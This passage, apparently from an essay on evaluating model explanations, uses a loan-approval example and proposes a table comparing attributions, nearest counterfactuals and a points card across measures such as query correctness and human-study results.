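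A lender can choose its model as well as its explanation, so it is useful to evaluate both. But when people fail to understand a model, the cause may be a bad explanation rather than the model itself. To tell which, researchers would have to test several explanations on each of several models. The best result for a model would show that people can understand it at least that well, but a poor result wouldn't rule out a better explanation that hadn't been tested.

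### A table instead of a ranking

A report could give each combination of model and explanation its own column, since results of this kind don't fit into a single ranking. For the loan example, most entries that need no human participants are already known.

| | Attributions | Nearest counterfactual | Points card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What separates this applicant from the average one? | What is the smallest change that brings approval? | How does the model score any applicant? |
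| What the reader also needs | Reference, score, pass mark, linearity | That no closer form is approved | Nothing |
| Queries right, wrong, unsettled | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| The same with a worse rule | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | – |
| Gain in people's accuracy over no explanation and over a random one | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reading time | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
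| Do people agree on what the names mean? | Names come from the form | Names come from the form | Names come from the form |
| Accuracy lost by replacing the model | None, model unchanged | None, model unchanged | None, same decisions as the formula |
| Help with a stated use, such as contesting a refusal | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

For a neural network, the table would report percentages with margins of error instead of counts, and would list planted and real models separately. It would also have a column for concept explanations, for which the row about names would matter most.
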